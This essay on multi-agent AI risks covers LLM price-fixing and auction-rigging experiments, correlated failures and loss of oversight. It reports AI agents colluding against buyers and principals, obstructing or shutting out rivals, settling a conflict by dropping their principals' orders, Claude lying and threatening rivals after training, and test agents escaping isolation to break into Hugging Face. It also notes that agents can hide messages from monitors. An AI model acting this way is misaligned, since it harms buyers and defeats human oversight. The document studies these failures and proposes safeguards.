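Whether coordination among agents counts as collusion doesn't depend only on who owns them. If a company auctions a task to three of its own agents, which are supposed to bid independently, and they agree on their bids, they cheat the company. Agents of rival companies can cooperate harmlessly, for example by adopting a common format for product descriptions. Competition law mostly treats a firm as a single actor, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* how the legal boundary of the firm will have to change for AI agents.

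### When price-fixing can last

Suppose n equal sellers offer identical goods. If all charge the agreed high price, they earn a total profit of M per round, so each gets M/n. A seller that charges a cent less takes all the customers and earns almost M in that round. From the next round on, the others charge no more than cost, and nobody makes a profit.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping to the agreement is worth

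M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(n(1 − δ))

Cheating is worth M. The agreement therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep an agreement to collude, two sellers must each value the next round at least 1/2 as much as the current one. The threshold rises to 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Each additional seller makes the agreement harder to keep, because a seller who honors it gets a smaller share while the profit from cheating stays the same.

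Collusion is easier to sustain when agents can change prices quickly. An agent that can reprice every few minutes has almost no reason to value the next round's profit less than this one's. Slow detection makes collusion harder to sustain. If the other sellers need k rounds to notice a price cut, the cheat earns the full monopoly profit M in each of those rounds, and collusion holds only if δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of sellers and δ is the weight each puts on the next round's profit relative to this one's. With three sellers, increasing the delay from one round to three raises the minimum δ from 0.67 to 0.87.

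For collusion to last, the sellers must also not know when the market will end. If they know which round is last, everyone cheats in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. Since everyone will cheat in the last round anyway, sellers have no way to deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The condition establishes when price-fixing can last, but it doesn't predict whether agents will arrive at it, because competitive pricing is always an equilibrium too. Bichler's group calls this "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Only experiments can show which outcome particular agents reach.

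### Rigging an auction for a task

Auctions for tasks have the same weakness. In the earlier example, three agents can do a task at costs of $2, $3 and $5. If each bids its true cost in a second-price auction, the $2 agent wins and receives $3. If the $3 agent agrees to bid $6 instead, the $2 agent still wins but receives $5. The two can share the extra $2, perhaps by taking turns to win, and the principal pays $2 more for the same work. If all three collude, only the principal's maximum price limits what they can charge.

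The second-price rule also makes such a deal more stable, even though it makes honesty the best policy for agents acting alone. To break the deal, the $3 agent would have to bid less than $2, and it would then receive $2 for work that costs it $3. Under the first-price rule, the $2 agent has to bid about $4.99 to collect the high price, so the $3 agent can bid $4.98 and gain $1.98.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bid won an item worth the same to both. Competing bidders would offer the full value and make no profit. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid far less, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round. When told that higher bids win more often, they bid nearly the full value and earned 0.6%. The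 most they could have earned was 50% each. The agents could communicate only through their bids.

### Experiments on pricing

Economists first saw collusion in programs much simpler than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in the long run. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a price cut with several rounds of low prices. But the programs needed very long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them.

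Language models don't need that training. Fish's group put them in the same simulated market, where two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge $1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge $1.92. In each of 300 rounds, two GPT-4 agents received up to 100 earlier rounds of prices and their own sales, wrote notes for the next round and set a price. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or telling them that their competitor was a program.

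Fish and colleagues ran each of two prompts 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and the average price was $1.69. The second just repeated that profit came first. It led to higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Two years later, in February 2026, they repeated the test of the second prompt with GPT-5.2, and the average price was still above the competitive level, at $1.79.

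To find out why, the researchers rewound runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 4 cents, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 4 cents. Notes about avoiding price wars are therefore one cause of the high prices, but the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

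The agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. That would hardly deter a seller that calculated the effect on its profits, so the agents seem to have kept prices up mostly because they expected that cutting them would start a price war, not because they had experienced one. An instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder in theory, left the average price at $1.69.

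Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a similar game, where all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When they had no direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. The private agreements are clearly collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret, because sellers with equal costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above 10 the price settled, which Anthropic does not report.

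Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of sellers. Their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, could not exchange messages, and were told to value the next round's profit 0.95 times as much as the current round's.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 22% | 195 |
| Three | 36% | 208 |
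| Four | 11% | 542 |
| Five | 3% | never within 1,000 |

A weight of 0.95 is enough for up to 20 sellers by the formula above. The formula applies only roughly because the products in this market were not identical, but the collapse at five still looks more like a failure to coordinate than a lack of patience. A private channel would solve that problem, which may be why up to eight of Anthropic's agents could agree on a price floor so quickly.

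### Dividing a market without a message

Agents can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested two firms, both run by the same model, that decided each round how much to make of two products. Each product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total quantity the firms made of it. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the product that was cheaper for one firm was more expensive for the other. The firms played 50 rounds without exchanging messages or knowing how many rounds there would be.

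The table compares two possible outcomes calculated from these numbers. The buyers' gain is the most they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| Per round | Both firms compete in both products | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' gain | 2,689 | 1,800 |

In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and the buyers' gain fell to 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% in the table's last column. Once a firm stopped making a product, it never started again. Returning with 20 units would have earned it an extra 200 in that round, but it would have lost 356 in every later round if the other firm had responded by competing in both products from then on. In that case, staying out is more profitable for any firm that values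 profit in the next round at least 36% as much as profit in the current one. The same thing happened when the two costs were 49 and 50, which left almost nothing to gain from specialising.

These figures also show how the test for dividing a market works. Under competition, the higher-cost firm makes 26.7 units of each product. Having the lower-cost firm make those units instead would be an ordinary division of labour, saving 267 per product and leaving nobody worse off. The harm comes from cutting the quantity from 73.3 to 60, which takes 889 from the buyers and gives the firms only 711, even with the savings included. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the products between them, but only a few also held back production at the buyers' expense.

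### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence predates language models and comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. An early version of a study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. As Keppo and colleagues note, the published version found that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted algorithms. That pattern suggests coordination, since an algorithm that was simply better at pricing should have raised margins for the first station to use it.

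Fish and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but firms can raise markups without colluding. Airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. These tools are too new to have produced much public data, so no one yet knows how often language-model agents collude outside simulations.

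### Limiting what agents can say and see

Closing private channels makes explicit agreements harder, but agents in most of these experiments kept prices high without any channel. Monitoring channels can also fail, because language models can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text.

Restricting what sellers know about each other may do more to prevent collusion. When one of two patient agents in Keppo's experiment could not see its rival's past prices, the price increase shrank from 22% to 7%. The agent without the data kept its price steady and did not respond when the other tried a higher one. The European Commission used a similar remedy when it made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases that they had not committed to, since such announcements let them signal their plans to each other. Buyers still need to compare prices, so a marketplace would have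 to show them the prices without giving competitors a convenient record.

How often an agent acts, and on what information, can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models to sell identical goods. Agents that set a price every round, using the full record of their own and their rivals' prices, could keep prices well above cost when they faced copies of themselves. Other agents received a summary every 25 rounds and replied with a set of probabilities, which software used to draw the prices. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards the competitive price. The two designs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the result.

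### Mixing different agents

If similar agents coordinate easily, variety among agents should reduce collusion. Keppo's group tested several kinds of variety and compared the results with the 22% increase that two patient copies of one model achieved.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| One patient agent, one that maximises only the current round's profit | 10% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
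| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One large and one small language model | 21% |

Differences in goals and methods disrupted coordination, but differences in model size did not, because the larger model held its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow. Using models from different companies may not reduce collusion either. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the market-division experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

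Some mixtures of agents can even keep prices up. In Bichler's experiments, one kind of agent sometimes held its price high while another regularly undercut it, and both priced above cost. Hadfield and Koh describe another remedy for programs that learn by trial and error, forcing them to try more prices. That should help most where collusion is accidental, as it seems to have been with the two copies of UCB.

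### Choosing auction rules

An auctioneer can make collusion harder to sustain by keeping bids sealed. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open auctions with rising prices are especially vulnerable to collusion, because bidders can signal to each other and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Sealed bids let one colluder undercut the others before they notice. This favours sealed first-price auctions for tasks when the same few agents bid against each other repeatedly. The drawback is that agents then have to guess how much to ask for, and the best-suited agent may lose.

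New bidders also help reduce collusion. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012, after which all three launched low-cost brands. Someone who auctions tasks to agents could occasionally invite an outside agent and set a maximum price based on what the work has cost before. This evidence comes from human markets, and results with programs are mixed. Lin's group reported that giving Q-learning bidders information about earlier bids reduced their collusion. The GPT-4 bidders in Fish's auctions had such information and still bid low under one of the two prompts.

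### Rules with penalties

The simplest rule against collusion is a sentence in the prompt that forbids it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared such a ban with rules that carried penalties, with 90 runs for each condition. They counted a run as severe collusion if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than two and a half times what competition would produce.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
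|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| A ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Published rules with penalties | 5.6% |

The ban made GPT-5 Mini collude more on average. But in Keppo's pricing game, the same model did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the effect may depend on the wording or the market.

Under the published rules, a program watched the quantities that the firms produced and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. The idea is to satisfy

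p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. In Lin's market, a firm gains 356 per round by dividing the products. If it has a 50% chance of a fine each round, the fine has to be at least 711. The fines in this experiment were 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. For a firm that earns 1,800, the smallest would be 630, which is slightly too little, and the next 1,350, which is more than enough.

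Penalties accounted for much of the large drop in collusion. Firms received 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension, so in most runs the agents did not simply obey the rules from the beginning. The drop should be interpreted with some caution, because the program punished concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured collusion in the same terms. Agents may have learned to avoid that pattern without giving buyers a better price. Rules like these could also punish a division of labour that saves costs.

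### Audits and the law

Asking an agent whether it colludes is of little use. When Fish's group asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the group's experiments. Reading an agent's reasoning is more informative but still not enough. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate but gave a misleading account of how it set its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately also charged more than the competitive price.

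Auditors therefore need to examine behaviour. Competition authorities already search bids for suspicious patterns, such as firms taking turns to win. Software agents allow a stronger test, because an auditor can copy an agent, show it a rival's price cut and record its response as many times as necessary. Bichler's results imply that the copy must have the same price history and schedule as the agent in use, since an audit of the model and prompt alone could miss what makes prices rise.

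Competition law deals best with explicit agreements. Agents that only watch each other's prices make no such agreement, and their principals may not know what the agents have learned. US officials have signalled that ignorance will not be a defence. Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department has also sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, over information sharing that could help competitors coordinate.

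Leniency is another legal tool that might suit agents. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while the other members paid €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose giving similar immunity to the first agent that reports a collusive scheme and provides its records, which would give each agent a reason to report the others. This could break up an explicit agreement, but agents that coordinate tacitly may have little to report.

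Banning an agent is less effective than banning a company, because the agent's developer can release a slightly altered copy the next day. Fines and bans therefore need to target the principal or the developer, who cannot change identity as easily.

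## Failures that no single agent intends

Colluding sellers profit from what they do, but a population of agents can also produce a result that is bad for all its members, even when each agent acted sensibly given what it knew. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on what the agents want and whether they ought to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have made some of them better off and none worse off. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing a lake as well as war.

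Specialisation affects both miscoordination and conflict. It makes agents less alike, but more knowledge is then held by only one agent, and the population comes to depend on each agent.

### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once in an early version of its game-building test, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the program) named "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

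A duplicate name is easy to fix. Sameness does more harm when people rely on a group's errors to cancel out. Suppose n agents each estimate a number, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If agents' errors are independent, averaging 100 estimates cuts the variance to 1% of a single estimate's. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.8, the variance stays above 80% of a single estimate's, however many agents take part.

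Using models from different companies may not lower ρ much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation, however, comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes. If two perfect forecasters both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical whichever way the coin lands. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that agreement is excessive only relative to some baseline, since models that all pass easy questions and all fail hard ones will often agree.

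### Congestion

Agents that make the same choices waste the most when they share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to communicate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This can happen without any agent being reckless. Suppose ten agents compete for slots in a system that gives each free slot to a request picked at random. If every agent asks once a second, each gets 10% of the slots. An agent that asks 30 times a second while the others ask once gets 77%. When all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back to 10%, and the system has 30 times as many requests to handle. An agent that then went back to asking once a second would get only 0.4%.

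Restraint has to bind every agent. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, proposes that the system enforce request quotas instead of relying on the agents' self-discipline. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare the problem to a fishing fleet in which 90 of 100 boats turn back after a warning about whales. The other ten bring home the catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

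Shared information can also crowd agents together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads every day. A road used by n of the 50 drivers took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, the average was 64 minutes. Adding a sentence that many drivers might follow the tip raised the average to 95 minutes, because nearly every agent expected the others to take the emptier road and so avoided it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, and the pattern lasted for 100 rounds.

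Twelve groups of 20 people stayed split almost evenly between the roads and averaged 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the information and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. The agents' habits differed much less from one another. The warning's effect depended on the model, adding only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 mini's average to between 70 and 75 minutes, but it did not reliably prevent crowding, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

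*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested whether nine agents could divide themselves between two servers. Each agent had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two, so a lead agent could have got eight jobs done by sending seven to A and two to B. All the agents received a record showing that A, which had been out of order, was working again. Agents running on four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, and about six jobs were finished.

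The researchers next added a random number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

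The two right-hand columns used the same prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together, so the gain for Sol and Gemini came from differences within the group. An explicit rule also helped Haiku, although the numbers alone had not. When agents with numbers below 0.22 were ordered to use B and the rest to use A, Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. When only the agents with low numbers were given orders, Haiku's result rose to 7.33 but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's agents without orders also chose B.

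Haiku's agents still all chose A when only six jobs were waiting or when they had a second chance to submit, but in those cases they lost nothing by making the same choice.

### What variety protects against

Specialists have different contexts and tools, so they are less likely to make the same choice at the same moment. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from ecology between functional diversity, where the parts of a system do different jobs, and response diversity, where parts doing the same job react differently to a disturbance. Protection against a shared error requires response diversity, so the functional diversity that comes from specialisation may not provide it.

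Suppose a job needs ten specialists, and each is unavailable 2% of the time. If failures are independent, all ten are available only 82% of the time, and adding a second agent for each speciality raises that to 99.6%. The second agent doesn't help when both run on the same model and the same input makes both fail.

Specialists can also learn habits that clash. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old, but newer ones would have the same problem if they could not communicate, because either rule works only when everyone follows it.

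Tests of mixing models have had uneven results. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rotated different models through the roles in code generation, hiring and peer review, and the harms of sameness persisted. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson had seven agents running on very small, older models compete for between one and six places. Johnson concludes that variety increases overload when places are scarce and reduces it when they are plentiful. However, the identical agents that did best under scarcity were hypothetical, and their results were calculated by assuming that each tried for a place with exactly the right probability. Identical agents that had to learn did worst of all, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer identical agents.

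### Facts that the group never hears

Agents that know different things can still fail as a group if they don't share the facts that matter. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices between two options, where the facts all four knew favoured the wrong one. Groups running on every model except Mythos 5 chose correctly at most 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

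*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, so the hill looks bad. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The bridge and the tunnel are both unsafe, but each danger becomes clear only when two agents combine what they know.

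Across 15 models, groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could combine facts once they had them, but had failed to share them without being made to.

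Asking agents to share everything helped much less. A short procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 reached 80% accuracy with this procedure. Appointing a dissenter was unreliable. Having one dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on a smaller set of tasks but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

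In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a central program decided after each message what the discussion needed next and which agent should speak. It could have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or it could call on one that had said little. Average accuracy across 12 models was 83%, compared with 26% when agents spoke in turn. Removing the option to call on quiet agents lowered accuracy the most. The program requires extra computation because it tries each possible step on a copy of the discussion before choosing one.

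Specialisation makes such procedures more necessary because a specialist knows more that the other agents don't, and it may not realise that a routine fact in its own field would answer another agent's question. Adding more specialists may also make the problem worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

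### A source that lies

Agents that believed whatever their colleagues said would solve the hidden-facts problem, but false reports could then mislead them. In a separate Anthropic test, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the model had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

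An agent that trusted all the others less would do better in this case but worse when facts are hidden, because the group then has to believe the one agent that disagrees. How much an agent trusts a claim therefore has to depend on who made it. Anthropic suggests giving agents something like reputation, courts and peer review, but did not test any of these in its experiments.

Reputation depends on several agents reporting on the same thing, which specialisation makes less common. If three scouts watch a road, two honest reports can expose a lie by the third, but if each road has its own specialist, the listener can discover a lie only by taking the road. A population can restore some overlap by having a second agent repeat part of the work, but this takes time to catch a liar. If a specialist lies in 20% of its reports and a second agent checks 10% of them at random, there is a 36% chance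 that no lie has been caught after 50 reports.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested agents that understood their orders perfectly but could not all carry them out. Three copies of one model worked on the same machine, and each had to convert the same program into a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to obstruct one another.

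With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but some of these truces came only after one agent had won by force, meaning that it shut the others out, and then reversed what it had done. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours.

A truce among agents also may not serve the people who gave the orders. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent had proposed a contest that it expected to win, and when it won, the other two gave up their tasks. Only one of the three orders could be carried out, but the people who gave them should have chosen which. In many other truces, the agents explained the problem and asked a person to step in.

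The experiment is a poor guide to how often such fights occur, because Anthropic planted the conflict and gave every agent full control of the machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* proposes removing both conditions by limiting each agent's permissions and halting work when agents repeatedly overwrite one another. A lead agent with real authority could also have settled on one language before work began. An ownership rule like the one in Baum's Hayek machine, where only the owner of a task may change it, could have done the same.

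Arbitration has had a partial test, since Cursor's neutral agent for merge conflicts was one of several changes that together made them much rarer.

Specialisation should make such fights rarer when each agent keeps to its own part of a system, but it moves them to where specialities meet. For example, an agent responsible for security may add a check that an agent responsible for speed removes, and both may be doing their jobs well. The only agent able to do a necessary step can also hold up all the others, much as a sole buyer in a chain of sales can leave the seller with nothing.

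### Cures that cause other failures

Measures against one kind of failure can encourage another. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for shared resources, which might have prevented the flood of job requests. But agents can also use communication to collude. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers used a private channel to fix prices.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the same tension in training. Agents that learn to cooperate fully may follow a group into something their principals never wanted, while agents that learn to resist others may become harder to work with. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared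 when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

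## Loss of human oversight

Anthropic could correct that behaviour because people had noticed it, traced it to the training and changed the training. Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it, and correct or stop it. The argument that large populations will escape oversight has four premises:

- Agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can review.
- Where roles emerged, no document says which agent does what.
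- Selection by profit favours whatever pays, which may not be what anyone wanted.
- Many agents and owners share responsibility for a result, so nobody clearly has to put it right.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes the incident as a swarm of agents organising itself inside an evaluation environment, and OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

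About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites the research institute METR. People had several chances to notice what the agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left the first note for others |
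| Late May | An OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 8 July | After a repair had erased the messages, agents started a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them with Hugging Face |

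OpenAI therefore had signs of the problem for at least seven weeks before it understood it. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board that a team had seen in May. The company failed in much the same way as the groups of agents in Li and colleagues' tests, where each member knew part of the answer but no one combined the parts.

Rao describes how some commentators see the incident as the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while others see an ordinary security failure with a badly isolated test. Much of the evidence fits the ordinary explanation. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. The test also gave agents no good way to give up. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of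 the tasks agents discussed on the board. But poor isolation doesn't by itself explain why hundreds of agents pooled their work, and checking each agent separately could miss such pooling.

### More actions than people can read

Anthropic points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The November Fermat run contradicts that assumption. Its agents wrote 2 billion tokens in little more than a day, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute, roughly a normal pace, would need more than 50 years of full-time work to get through them. Lean checked the proof, but it can't detect whether an agent did something forbidden along the way, and most kinds of work have no equivalent of Lean.

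The Hugging Face incident left a smaller record of 70,000 messages and files, which was still too large for the investigators to read in full. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If all three had read one message or file a minute for eight hours a day, they would have covered about 12% of the record.

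A reviewer who reads a random sample of agents' actions will see common behavior but will probably miss rare events. If 1% of actions break a rule, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If only one action in 10,000 breaks the rule, the chance is 3%.

Software can examine every action. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning its models write before they act, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour.

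Monitors also create work for people. If 10 of a million actions are harmful, a monitor that flags 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 are real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too.

A quick, correct alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In 2.5 hours, 1,000 agents that each act once a minute would take 150,000 actions.

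In August, OpenAI had announced a stricter rule for the most severe alerts: staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI may not have classed the September alert as that severe. In July the monitors were off, and in September a person was already looking at the problem, so the amount of text was not why people were slow in either incident.

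### Roles that nobody wrote down

The agents in the Hugging Face incident divided their work without being told to. Some looked for weaknesses in systems, while others handled communication or coordination. Agents also offered their expertise in exchange for help. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) discusses a gentler example, a simulated world built by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler. They did not assign any agent to explore, build or maintain things, but agents came to specialise in each.

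When agents have no assigned roles, an overseer has nothing to compare their behaviour with. If a lead tells a worker to change a shop's price pages and the worker opens the payroll files, something is clearly wrong. But opening the same files could be either a mistake or a new speciality if nobody told the worker what to do.

People can still work out the roles afterwards if they have good records. Language-model agents usually coordinate in text, and OpenAI reconstructed who did what from messages and written reasoning. An overseer could do the same during a run by having software sort each agent's recent actions by type. The structure that emerges may make this easier. The agents in SwarmWorld formed neighbourhoods with a few local hubs and some agents that linked one neighbourhood to another. Watching the hubs and linking agents might reveal much of what the population was doing, although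 the overseer would have to keep checking that they were still the important ones.

Human oversight depends on people being able to read what agents write to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns that communication between agents may drift until people can no longer understand it.

Even perfect knowledge of each agent may not be enough to oversee a population of them. Baronchelli and colleagues had language-model agents play a game in which two agents earned a reward if they picked the same name. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent had shown that preference by itself, so an inspector who tested the agents separately would have missed it.

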